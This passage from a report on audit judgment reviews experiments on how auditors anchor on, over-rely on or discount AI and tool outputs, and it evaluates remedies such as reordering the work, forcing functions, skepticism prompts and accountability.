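Sam's one-page memo describes the task, lists five types of data, gives the chart titles, and reports the 16 hours spent finding and checking the data and the four spent choosing a format. It says that the work included verifying the data's reliability but does not give the results. A reader unsure whether to trust the headcount figures would have had to ask Sam, who on a real engagement might have left the firm by then.

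The hours show how hard Sam worked, which may be why the researchers included them, but they don't show whether the test provides sufficient appropriate evidence, which a reviewer has to judge. The memo below adds what an auditor would need to act on the charts and to question them. No experiment has tested this fuller version, and the entries are invented for the sales case.

| Entry | Example |
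|---|---|
| Purpose | To find overstated sales by comparing them with data that are harder to falsify |
| Data and reasons for choosing them | Headcount from payroll and floor space from leases, because both usually rise with sales |
| Checks and their results | Headcount agreed with payroll tax returns in 11 of 12 months, and a late return explained the other |
| What counts as an alarm | Sales rise while the measures fall by more than 5% |
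| What to do about an alarm | Ask management for the reason, check it against leases and payroll, and inform the manager |
| Known weaknesses | Outsourcing reduces headcount without reducing sales, and a small fraud will not show up |
| Past results | One alarm in four years, which a factory closure explained |
| Decisions left to the user | Whether to add customer numbers, and whether 5% suits this client |
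| Last change | Author, date and what changed |

The entries on alarms address the failure in the experiment, where auditors saw the fall but did not pursue it. The known weaknesses and past results guard against the opposite error by giving the reader reasons to doubt a reassuring chart. The user's decisions give them back a little control, which a memo alone cannot do.

The builder is the obvious person to write most of this but, after 20 hours of work on the test, may be slow to see its weaknesses or reluctant to point them out. Another auditor can write the entry on weaknesses after trying to make the test fail, for example by checking whether it would have caught a known fraud at another client.

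The memo should stay short. Of the auditors who received Sam's memo and remembered that Sam had built the charts, one in four later said there had been no memo. Of those who never received one, more than half thought they had. A firm can put the alarm threshold and the weaknesses next to the charts and keep the rest on the page behind them, where the reviewer can find it.

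## Ordering the work: forming a view before seeing the output

A firm can also change the order of the work so that auditors commit to a view before the tool's output or the client's figure can influence them.

Something people see first can influence their decision as an anchor or as a default. An anchor pulls their own estimates toward it, even when it is irrelevant to the question. A default stands as the answer until somebody changes it. If a program shows a patent value of €60 million before the auditor has thought about the patent, that value is an anchor. If the program also enters the €60 million in the workpaper, the value is a default too.

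### Forming an expectation before seeing the balance

Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013) studied the client's own figure as an anchor on auditors' judgment in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance of Analytical Procedures?* They theorize that a person with a number in mind recalls mainly facts that fit it, and that these facts still come to mind most easily when the person later looks for explanations.

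The researchers tested this with 59 senior auditors from a Big 4 firm, who had about four years' experience on average. Each performed an analytical procedure on a manufacturer's gross profit. The manufacturer reported $20.03 million, 15% more than the year before. That was about $1 million too high because management had not properly updated its standard costs (the planned costs it uses to value products) to match actual costs. All the auditors saw three years of audited statements. Before forming an expectation, 31 of them also saw the current year's figures, while the other 28 saw those figures only afterward.

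Everyone then received five possible causes of the rise and the result of one audit procedure for each. Two of the causes would have meant the balance was right. The other three were errors, one of which was the true cause.

| | Saw the balance first | Formed an expectation first |
|---|---|---|
| Average expectation ($ million) | 19.74 | 18.09 |
| Reasonableness of the balance before investigating (1 to 10) | 6.5 | 4.3 |
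| Identified the true cause | 13% | 54% |
| Reasonableness of the balance after investigating (1 to 10) | 6.2 | 5.1 |

The anchor also seems to have affected how the auditors used the evidence. Six of those who saw the balance first ranked the most useful audit procedure as the most relevant, but only two of the six identified the true cause. In the other group, 14 of 16 did.

Forming an expectation first did not make the auditors' expectations more accurate. The correct gross profit was about $19.03 million. The average expectation was about $0.7 million too high among auditors who saw the client's balance first and $0.9 million too low among those who formed an expectation first. The lower figure helped because it was independent of the client's, which left a gap large enough to raise doubts. That independence could also cause needless work, since the average expectation would have been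 $0.9 million below even a correct balance. No auditor in the experiment saw a correct balance, so nobody knows how often they would have challenged one.

Standard-setters have long recognized the problem. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the US standard on analytical procedures specifies expectations "developed by the auditor" because research suggests that unaudited balances can unduly influence auditors' expectations. But Pike and colleagues say that firms cannot simply require auditors to form expectations before seeing any current-year figures, and they cite research in which instructions, accountability and experience failed to remove the bias. A firm can more easily withhold a tool's output, because software can hide it until the auditor enters a figure. But the experiment did not involve a tool, so its results apply to tools only by analogy.

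### Judging a test before seeing its result

A reassuring result can make the test that produced it look stronger than it is. Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004) examined this in two experiments in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* The figures below come from their October 2004 working paper and may differ from those published in a 2005 supplement of *Auditing: A Journal of Practice & Theory* (supplement reviewed in Quick, 2006).

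In the first experiment, 65 supervising seniors tested a bank's interest income by multiplying the average of the opening and closing loan balances by an average interest rate. This aggregated procedure is imprecise because it works from broad totals and ignores how lending changed during the year. For some seniors, the result differed from the recorded income by $792,300, more than the materiality of $525,000. For the others, the difference was only $146,200. The researchers produced the two versions by swapping some of the quarterly loan figures, so the procedure was equally weak in both.

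The seniors rated the strength of the evidence from 1 to 7. Those who found no significant difference gave the procedure an average of 3.9, and those who found one gave it 2.9. Everyone then repeated the calculation with quarterly balances and separate rates for each type of loan, and the new calculation indicated a material misstatement. When they rated the original procedure again, the first group's average was 2.7 and the second group's was 2.8.

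The seniors therefore seem to have understood the weakness, but those with a reassuring result did not think about it until they saw a better calculation. They may not have wanted to, since 56 of 68 auditors from the same training program said that an auditor would rather find no significant difference, mostly because it means less work. *The Use Of Substantive Aggregate Analytical Procedures* (2012) describes a later experiment in which auditors also relied on such results when assessing the likelihood of a misstatement.

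The second experiment tested a remedy on 84 other supervising seniors and 90 graduate auditing students. Before calculating anything, half of the participants had to list at least one weakness of the procedure as the team had used it the year before. Everyone's procedure then showed no significant difference, although the income was materially misstated.

| Average strength of the evidence (1 to 7) | Not asked for weaknesses | Asked for weaknesses first |
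|---|---|---|
| Supervising seniors | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Graduate students | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The question lowered the seniors' ratings (p < 0.001) but made no detectable difference to the students' (p = 0.64). The researchers conclude that the question works by reminding auditors of what they already know. The students had taken an introductory auditing course but had no training in what makes an expectation precise. Their ratings started low but could have gone lower, since they fell from 2.9 to 1.8 after the students saw the quarterly calculation. Students and seniors also differ in other ways, so the experiment supports the conclusion about knowledge but doesn't prove it.

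If the conclusion is right, experienced auditors may be in the students' position when they use an unfamiliar tool. A senior who knows that annual averages hide seasonal changes may have no idea what makes a machine-learning model miss a false journal. Auditors in that position will think of few weaknesses when asked, so the firm should first teach them where the tool fails, using its error rates and the weaknesses listed in its development memo. Auditors can also have gaps in their knowledge of familiar procedures. *Auditors' Assessment and Incorporation of Expectation Precision in Evidential Analytical Procedures* (McDaniel and Simmons, 2007) found that when an account was hard to predict, auditors' judgments of precision did not reflect how detailed the data were.

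Asking only for weaknesses might also make auditors doubt a strong procedure. The experiment could not detect this because it included only a weak one. A firm can instead ask auditors which kinds of misstatement a procedure would catch and which it would miss, and try the question on both a strong and a weak procedure. The question helps only if it widens the gap between auditors' ratings of the two.

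### Removing pre-filled answers

Audit firms often copy last year's risk ratings and supporting evidence into this year's workpaper, so the old ones stay in place unless the auditor changes them. Bonner, Majors and Ritter (2018) found that this makes auditors miss changes in risk. Bonner and Majors (2025) found the same effect in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* and tested a remedy.

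The participants were 111 audit staff with an average of about 14 months' experience. Each rated 19 risk factors for a client from 1 to 5. Since the previous year, eight of the risks had risen, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. About half of the staff had pre-filled workpapers and the rest had blank ones, but everyone could open last year's workpaper in a separate file.

Half of the staff in each group also read guidance in which their firm asked them to focus on whether each risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and not to worry about the exact rating. The firm also explained that correctly raising a rating makes the team more likely to detect misstatements, and that correctly lowering one saves hours.

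| | Changed risks rated correctly (of 14) | Unchanged risks rated correctly (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled, no guidance | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Pre-filled, with guidance | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank, no guidance | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Blank, with guidance | 10.11 | 3.89 |

For a changed risk, the researchers counted any rating that moved in the right direction as correct. Without the guidance, staff with pre-filled workpapers caught 2.4 fewer changes than those with blank ones (p < 0.001). With it, the gap was 0.85, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The direct test of whether the guidance reduced the harm from pre-filling gives only weak evidence that it did (p = 0.06 one-sided, about 0.13 two-sided). There is better evidence for the simpler claim that the guidance helped staff with pre-filled workpapers (p = 0.006, one-sided).

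The researchers designed the guidance to counter three possible reasons for keeping a default. Auditors may take a pre-filled rating as a sign that the firm finds it acceptable. They may expect to regret a mistake more if they made it by changing a rating than by leaving it alone. Keeping a rating also takes less effort than choosing another. Questionnaire answers gave some support for the firm's apparent approval and for effort as reasons, but none for regret. In the 2018 study, reminders to be skeptical and not simply rely on earlier audits had not worked.

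Blank workpapers have a drawback too. Staff who used them without guidance rated 70% of the changed risks correctly, compared with 53% for staff with pre-filled workpapers, but only 63% of the unchanged risks, compared with 91%. Most of the risks in the experiment had changed, which may be unusual in practice. If only ten of a client's 100 risks had changed, then at the same rates staff with blank workpapers would catch about 1.7 more of the changes but make about 26 more wrong ratings among the other 90. Blank workpapers would be worthwhile only if missing a change were about 15 times as bad as wrongly altering an unchanged rating. With guidance added to pre-filled workpapers, staff would catch about 1.3 more changes, and the small loss of accuracy on unchanged risks in the experiment could easily be due to chance.

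A tool that enters its own risk score in the rating field would create the same kind of default, although this experiment did not test one. A firm can leave the field blank for types of item where the tool has a poor record, such as the unusual journals in the earlier example, and let the tool fill it in for the rest.

### Cognitive forcing functions

In research on human use of AI, designs that interrupt quick acceptance are called cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes partly from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis encourage doctors to think again. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI-assisted decisions in an experiment with 199 people recruited online.

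Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had one of three forcing designs, in which they made their own decision before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Another group had no AI. The results below are for identifying the ingredient to remove.

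| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall accuracy. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals. The averages imply that, on those meals, people were right about 72% of the time when they saw the AI's suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. The forcing designs therefore seem to have slightly increased under-reliance. This trade-off may suit an auditor checking items that a tool has cleared, but it would be harmful for items the tool has flagged. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

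The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a 30-second delay. Deciding first does, however, give a firm the record of first views it needs to measure reliance.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who liked and trusted the system more generally did worse when it was wrong, so a firm that keeps only the designs its auditors enjoy may drop the more protective ones. The benefits also varied with need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people who scored high on it, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among those who scored low, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

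Recent reviews are less encouraging about forcing in professional settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about violence risk, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. It also cites a test in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but worked less well than complete solutions. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), forcing designs often make a system less usable and less satisfying. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort, lower performance or reduce trust.

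These designs also take time. A 30-second wait for each of 400 journals would add three hours and 20 minutes, and the auditor might not spend the wait thinking about the journal. Recording a first view on every journal would take longer still. Firms will therefore have to limit these designs to a small number of items.

The software should choose items at random and ask auditors for their view of each one before showing any scores. If a firm tried to save time by asking only about items the tool had cleared, auditors would soon learn that being asked meant the tool had found no problem. Auditors' views on the random sample would also show the firm which kinds of problem both they and the tool tend to miss.

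### Asking for a reason either way

If auditors must write a paragraph to override a tool but can accept its output with one click, accepting is easier even when the workpaper is blank. A firm can remove this imbalance by asking for a reason of similar length in both cases. The closest test of this is the experiment by Bonner and Majors, in which staff using blank workpapers had to enter evidence for every rating, whether or not it had changed. But the blank workpapers also had no pre-filled rating, so the experiment cannot show how much the request for evidence contributed.

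A reason for accepting an output should refer to something other than the output, such as "agreed to the signed contract and the bank receipt", so that a reviewer has something to check. "The tool rated this journal low risk" only repeats the output. If auditors have to write reasons for hundreds of routine items, they will probably start copying them from one item to the next, so the firm should require reasons only where the tool's output would replace other testing.

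### A reordered analytical procedure

Suppose a team is auditing a bank's interest income from commercial loans. Materiality is $500,000 and performance materiality is $375,000. The firm's tool predicts income of $17.6 million from the opening and closing loan balances and an average interest rate, the same method the seniors used in the experiment by Glover and colleagues. The bank has recorded $17.5 million. An auditor who opened the tool first would see a difference of only $100,000 and would probably accept the balance.

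In the reordered procedure, the software hides both figures until the auditor has completed three steps.

1. The auditor writes down what the tool would catch and what it would miss. It would catch a large error in a year of steady lending. It uses only two loan balances, however, so it would give a wrong prediction if the bank made most of its new loans late in the year.
2. The auditor forms an expectation from quarterly loan balances, after testing them against loan agreements and payments. The loans stood at $200 million for three quarters and $240 million in the fourth, and they earn 8% a year, or 2% a quarter. The expected income is therefore three quarters at $4.0 million and one at $4.8 million, or $16.8 million. This avoids two faults that ASCPA's *Detecting Fraud with Analytical Procedures* describes, which are assuming that the balance will match last year's and failing to test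 the underlying data.
3. The auditor sets a threshold of $350,000, which is below performance materiality, and saves it with the expectation. The software records the time and asks for a reason for any later change.
4. The auditor opens the tool's prediction, which is $800,000 higher than the expectation, and looks for the cause. The tool averaged $200 million and $240 million, as if lending had grown evenly, but the payments show that the new loans began on 1 October. The auditor therefore keeps the expectation of $16.8 million. If the payments had shown steady growth, the auditor would have changed the expectation and recorded the evidence.
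5. The auditor opens the recorded balance. It is $700,000 above the expectation, which is twice the threshold.
6. The auditor lists possible causes, including at least one error and at least one that would make the balance right, and works out what each would require. A higher interest rate on the $40 million of new loans would explain the difference only if they earned about 15% a year, and the agreements state 8%. Interest that the bank began to record about two and a half months too early would also explain it, so the auditor checks the start dates in the bank's interest calculation.
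7. The auditor records the decision and the reason for it. The bank's calculation starts in mid-July, although it paid out the loans on 1 October, so the auditor rejects the tool's prediction and proposes an adjustment.

The main difficulty is that auditors often know the recorded balance before they start. The team can give the first three steps to a staff member who has not worked on the account. The team can also choose the method and threshold during interim work, before the bank has closed its books, then add the fourth-quarter loan balance when it becomes available.

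## Skepticism prompts and other short written exercises

A prompt is easier to introduce than a change in the order of the work, which requires changing the software and the procedure. The auditor only reads an instruction or completes a short exercise before starting, and the firm hopes that these few minutes will change how the auditor treats the evidence that follows.

The three main kinds of prompt each assume a different cause of poor reliance. A general instruction to be skeptical or to review every output assumes that auditors are not careful enough. A motivation prompt, which reminds auditors what they find interesting in the work, assumes that interested auditors look at more evidence. A self-affirmation exercise, in which auditors write about something they do well, assumes that they discount a tool because it threatens their sense of being good at their job. Unlike the request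 to list a procedure's weaknesses before running it, these prompts give auditors nothing specific to look for in the tool or the test.

### Greater caution and better discrimination

An auditor who reads "be skeptical" may reject more outputs without getting better at choosing which ones to reject. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, has separate measures for these two changes.

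Suppose a tool clears journals as ordinary, and the signal to be detected is a wrong all-clear. Let H be the share of wrong all-clears that the auditor overrides, and F the share of right all-clears that the auditor overrides. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

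c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures discrimination, or how well the auditor tells right outputs from wrong ones. It is zero when the auditor overrides both equally often. The criterion, c, is how much suspicion the auditor needs before overriding an output. An auditor with a lower c is more cautious and tests more of everything.

Suppose the firm in the earlier case of 200 all-clears tells its auditors to be more skeptical, and they respond only by testing more. Intervention B from that case is shown for comparison.

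| | Before | With the instruction | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective override (of 30) | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Detrimental override (of 170) | 34 | 64 | 25 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 145 | 121 | 163 |
| Total cost | 454 | 364 | 265 |

The instruction lowers the criterion but does not change discrimination. The team makes 24 fewer correct decisions because it misses six fewer misstatements but runs 30 more needless tests. The firm still gains if a missed misstatement costs more than five times as much as a needless test. If the 200 outputs were alarms, the same extra overrides would raise the cost from 701 to 1,295. B helps in both cases because it improves discrimination.

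### An instruction to stay skeptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such an instruction on 131 people who were not auditors. Sixty-one were students who came to a laboratory at Paderborn University in Germany, and 70 took part online.

Each participant did one of two image tasks. In the first, participants sorted geometric shapes into two types. They had to work out the rules from examples, and the rules combined a shape's color, its proportions and the direction of its curved side. In the second, they judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real photographs or made by an image generator. Everyone classified 216 images without help and returned within ten days to classify the same images again with advice from what they believed was an AI.

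The researchers had in fact written the advice themselves, so they knew which of it was wrong. They set its accuracy at 90% for the first three blocks of 24 images, lowered it to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three, and returned it to 90% for the last three. A tool's accuracy might fall in this way when a client changes its business, though it would not usually recover by itself.

All participants read that the AI had done very well in testing but could still make errors, and that they should use it. About half also read that some errors might be obvious to a human, that intuition was useful for spotting the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

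| | Neutral instruction | Instruction to stay skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Followed wrong advice | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Telling right advice from wrong (d′) | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Criterion for rejecting advice (c) | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The last two rows apply the formulas above to the combined counts for each group. The skeptical group was very slightly more inclined to reject advice but no better at choosing which advice to reject. The differences in how often the groups followed advice are small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers' own test favors the hypothesis of no difference.

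Peters and Scharlau used d′ differently, to measure how well participants told the two types of image apart, so their criterion measures a leaning toward one answer, such as "real", rather than caution about the AI. On average, d′ was 0.95 without advice and 1.83 with it. The gain was 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the skeptical group, with plausible ranges that overlap almost entirely. According to the abstract, the skeptical instruction worsened performance. In the discussion section, they describe no change with a small tendency to worsen, which fits the figures better.

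There is somewhat firmer evidence that the skeptical group gained less than the neutral group when the advice was right. The difference was 0.13, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce. Wrong advice harmed the skeptical group less, but by only 0.07, which could easily be chance. The result also varied across the four versions of the experiment. The instruction helped with the shapes in the laboratory, seemed to do harm with the same shapes online, and made little difference with the pictures.

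The instruction also did not protect people while the advice was getting worse. Average d′ fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 in both groups, and returned to about 2.0 when the advice improved. Participants noticed the decline, and by the end of the bad phase they reported less trust and more distrust. These ratings had not recovered by the end of the session, yet participants went back to using the advice as before. This is another reason for a firm to count decisions and not rely on questionnaires about trust.

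The participants could do little with an instruction to review the advice, since they had only the image to check it against. An auditor can look up a contract or a bank receipt, so the same instruction may achieve more in an audit, particularly if it names something to check. *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on choosing job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard, gives some support for specific instructions. People told about possible errors in the system checked its recommendations more thoroughly, while people reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not. Those who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful people may both check more and choose better.

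The same paper describes a flight-simulator study by Skitka and colleagues in which participants who were taught what automation bias is and told to verify the system did better than those who were only told to verify it and those who received no prompt. A firm that uses such prompts should therefore explain the error it is worried about. "This model was not trained on data from the client's new subsidiary, so check the items it clears there against contracts" gives an auditor more to act on than "exercise professional skepticism". General reminders to be skeptical also failed in the research by Bonner and colleagues on pre-filled workpapers.

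A general instruction to be skeptical also doesn't specify what the auditor should doubt. In the loan-loss case, a senior who doubted the AI system's figure moved closer to the bank's own estimate, and so might have felt skeptical while becoming easier on the client.

### Writing about one's strengths

In research on experienced auditors in the Netherlands, doubt about AI seems to have come from how the auditors felt about themselves. Audit firms now praise digital skills and train their staff in them, while many senior people built their careers on accounting knowledge and judgment. In *Coping with changing skill requirements*, a 2025 working paper published in *Contemporary Accounting Research* in 2026, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues predicted that auditors who see digital skills as their weak point would feel "disaffirmed", meaning less adequate as professionals, and would defend themselves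 by discounting advice that relied heavily on AI.

The researchers ran two experiments, on paper and in person, at technical training sessions and summer schools of several major firms. In the first, the auditors ranked their professional skills, mostly putting analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skill and others about their weakest. Immediately afterward, they worked through an audit case that they believed was unrelated to the writing.

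In the case used in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026), the client's management proposed an aggressive discount rate for a fair-value estimate, which for an asset usually means a rate that is too low. A valuation specialist pointed this out. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same for all participants, and only the specialist's use of AI varied, from lower to higher.

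Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied more heavily on AI. They also rated the specialist as less competent and the advice as poorer, and they were more willing to accept management's rate. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice in this way.

The first experiment could not show whether writing about strengths helped or writing about weaknesses did harm, so the second added a neutral group that wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. The auditors who wrote about their strengths gave AI-supported advice more weight than the neutral group did, so writing about strengths seems to have helped. The researchers also suggest that many auditors are in a disaffirmed state much of the time. If so, the neutral group should have behaved much like the auditors who wrote about their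 weaknesses, but neither the researchers' summary nor the university's report gives that comparison.

Neither account gives an effect size, though Gies Business reports that Sebastian Stirnkorb, one of the researchers, called the effects "really strong" and consistent across additional tests. To judge how useful the exercise is, a firm needs the average discount rates and the number of auditors in each group from the journal article.

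The first experiment has another possible explanation. Auditors who have just spent several minutes thinking about their weak IT skills may reasonably conclude that they can't judge an AI's work, and so rely less on advice based on it. The low ratings of the specialist's competence fit the defensive explanation better, since doubting your own skills is no reason to think less of the specialist's. But people also adjust such ratings to justify a decision.

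### Whether the exercise would help bad advice too

As in the loan-loss experiment, the advice was right in every version of the case, so the results can't show whether the exercise removed a prejudice and let auditors judge the advice on its merits, or made them more willing to accept any advice. The invented figures below show why the difference matters.

| | Without the exercise | If it removes only the prejudice | If it makes auditors more agreeable |
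|---|---|---|---|
| Accept sound advice | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Accept flawed advice | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Telling sound advice from flawed (d′) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The published experiments could measure only the first row, where the two outcomes look identical.

The theory favors the middle column. If auditors discount AI to protect their self-regard, an auditor who feels secure has no need to do so, and can also admit to finding a fault in the specialist's work. Feeling secure about their analytical skills might even encourage auditors to look more closely. But a person who has just written about being good at their job may feel less need to check. The group that gave the advice more weight had no additional evidence that it was sound.

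If writing about strengths also led auditors to give more weight to the advice of a specialist who relied less on AI, the exercise probably made them more open to specialists in general. If it raised only the weight they gave to AI-supported advice, it probably reduced a prejudice against AI. Even then, an auditor without that prejudice might still fail to notice a bad input.

A direct test would need a second version of the case in which the specialist makes a mistake that an experienced auditor could find, such as taking the discount rate from companies in a different industry. The firm would give both versions to auditors who had done the exercise and to auditors who had written about their commute. The test should also include a specialist who wrongly supports management, because accepting that advice, like accepting a wrong all-clear, is the more dangerous mistake.

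Until someone runs such a test, the exercise suits a firm that has found its experienced auditors discounting sound AI-supported advice, but it would be a poor choice for a team that accepts nearly all AI-supported advice. Auditors who are confident in their digital skills may also gain little because, according to the theory, they have no threat to recover from.

The researchers suggest calling AI training "skill building" instead of "upskilling", because "upskilling" implies that people lack skills now. They did not test this wording separately. They also say that affirmation doesn't replace the training.

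### Reminding auditors why the work interests them

Unlike self-affirmation, which addresses how auditors feel about themselves, a motivation prompt addresses how they feel about the task. Kadous and Zhou (2019), in *How Does Intrinsic Motivation Improve Auditor Judgment in Complex Audit Tasks?*, studied intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake and not for a reward. In the prompt, auditors rank a list of intrinsic reasons for doing their work by importance. A control group ranks items unrelated to auditing, so that both groups spend the same time.

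Holmstrom and Peters report in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* that auditors whose intrinsic motivation was more prominent in their minds attended to a broader set of information, processed it more deeply and considered more relevant evidence before concluding. Of the effects researchers hope prompts will have, this one is most likely to help auditors tell wrong outputs from right ones, because an auditor can recognize a wrong output only by seeing something that contradicts it.

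Later work supports the idea that the prompt helps with unwelcome evidence. An auditor under pressure to keep a client happy or finish on time has a reason to prefer one conclusion, and tends to look at the evidence for it. Zhou's *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment* found that the prompt led auditors to consider more of the evidence against the conclusion their incentives favored, and that those incentives then influenced their judgments less. Zhou's earlier dissertation, *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, found no sign that holding auditors accountable under auditing standards had the same effect.

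Motivation may also affect whether auditors act on what they find. *Fostering Intrinsic Motivational Orientation* summarizes research by Kadous, Proell, Rich and Zhou on whether leaders who focus on intrinsic motivation make audit staff more willing to raise problems. Holmstrom and Peters cite this research as evidence that such leaders do. That would help auditors like those who inherited the sales charts, noticed the fall in staff and floor space, and mostly kept it to themselves.

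These results concern audit evidence in general, so whether the prompt makes auditors better at using a tool still has to be inferred. If a tool reports no problem and nothing else on file contradicts it, auditors may need more than motivation to overturn that result.

Holmstrom and Peters also propose to study the prompt and AI together, but their question is about motivation. They suspect that handing work to generative AI lowers auditors' motivation, and that the loss carries over to the next task, which the auditors do themselves. They draw on self-determination theory, in which motivation depends on feeling in control, competent and connected to other people. An auditor who watches a program complete a procedure makes fewer decisions, learns less by doing and talks to fewer colleagues.

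Two planned experiments will each include 120 auditors. In the first, junior auditors will either examine a bank's loan-loss estimates themselves or have a ChatGPT-type program do most of the work, for the same length of time, and then answer questions about their motivation. In the second, more senior auditors will do the same task, rank either intrinsic motivators or unrelated items, and then work on a different client's loan-loss allowance without AI.

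That client's case will contain some problems that auditors can find by reading one prominent fact, such as the state of the market, and harder ones that require connecting facts, such as the returns on a type of property and developments in the region where it is located. The software will record how long auditors spend on each piece of information. If automation reduces auditors' motivation and the prompt restores it, the prompt should help most among those who had just used AI, and their performance on the harder problems should indicate whether they were thinking more deeply.

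The proposal is a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the design before the researchers collect data. It contains no results, and none appear to be public. The second experiment has about 30 auditors in each of its four groups, enough to reliably detect only a large difference between the prompt's effects with and without AI, so an inconclusive result would not rule out a smaller one. For now, it would be premature to present the prompt to a firm as a proven remedy for the effects of automation.

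### How long a prompt lasts

The evidence covers very short periods. Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction once and tracked its effect through a single session. The Dutch auditors did their writing immediately before one case. Holmstrom and Peters plan sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, with the ranking exercise between two tasks. These designs can show whether a prompt changes the next decision, but not whether the effect lasts through the weeks of an audit's busy season.

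Repetition might weaken the written exercises in particular. The Dutch auditors didn't know that writing about their skills had anything to do with the specialist's advice. If the same exercise appeared in the workpaper above every AI-supported valuation, auditors would soon guess its purpose, and some might resent it. Others would paste in an earlier answer. A ranking exercise has the same weakness, since an auditor who ranked the same eight motivators a few days earlier has little new to think about.

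Reminders may have a different effect. Peters and Scharlau compare their result with two studies of warnings about AI chatbots. Metzger and colleagues showed a disclaimer once, before the conversation, and it did not change users' attitudes to the output. Bo and colleagues kept a disclaimer on the screen throughout, and over-reliance fell. The studies also differed in other ways, but a short, specific warning beside each relevant output is reasonable to try, though people may no longer read it after a month.

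Experiencing a tool's mistakes may affect people for longer than reading about them. *Check the box!* cites process-control studies in which people who encountered errors during training relied less on the system in later tests. A firm should also include the tool's successes in such training, as in the diagnosis.

The need for a prompt may also change. Holmstrom and Peters warn that the effects they predict may partly reflect the novelty of generative AI and could shrink as auditors get used to it. The threat that experienced auditors feel from digital skills could shrink in the same way.

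A firm can directly measure how a prompt's effect decays with repeated use. It could give a group of auditors four practice sets over two months, with half the group reading the prompt before each set and the other half doing a neutral exercise of the same length. Each set would mix right and wrong outputs so that the firm could calculate d′ and c. If the prompt improves d′ in the first set but not in the third, the firm should save it for occasional use, such as the day a team receives a specialist's report on a major estimate. If only c moves, the auditors have become more or less cautious, and the firm can decide whether it wanted that based on how much each kind of error harms it.

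## Accountability, review and rewards

The effect of a written exercise may fade, but auditors know throughout an engagement that other people will judge their work. A manager will review the workpaper, the firm will compare the hours with the budget, and an inspector may open the file a year later. What these people ask about and reward can change how an auditor treats a tool.

A firm can hold auditors accountable for whether a decision turned out to be right (the outcome) or for how they reached it (the process). A supervisor can state a concern before the work starts, for example that last year's team challenged the client too little. A firm can also reward follow-up that made sense on the evidence, even if it found nothing. All of these can make auditors check more, but they can also push auditors toward whatever is easiest to defend, which may be the tool's answer, the client's or the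 partner's.

### Accountability for the outcome

People who face consequences for a mistake have a reason to check an output more carefully before accepting it. Haduong and Smith (2024) tested this outside auditing in *Raising the Stakes*. Online participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

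Of the 85 people in the analysis, 40 expected fixed pay and 45 expected a bonus that shrank with each mistake. On half of the reviews, each mistake took $0.80 off a possible $2 bonus, so three mistakes eliminated it. On the other half, each mistake took $0.10 off a possible $1 bonus.

When the stakes were high, people on a bonus who had first answered wrongly switched to a correct AI answer more often than people on fixed pay (p = 0.008). People on the bonus were no better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong (p = 0.995). When the stakes were low, they kept their right answers less often than people on fixed pay (p = 0.013). Overall accuracy was 49% with the bonus and 48% with fixed pay, no better than a coin toss.

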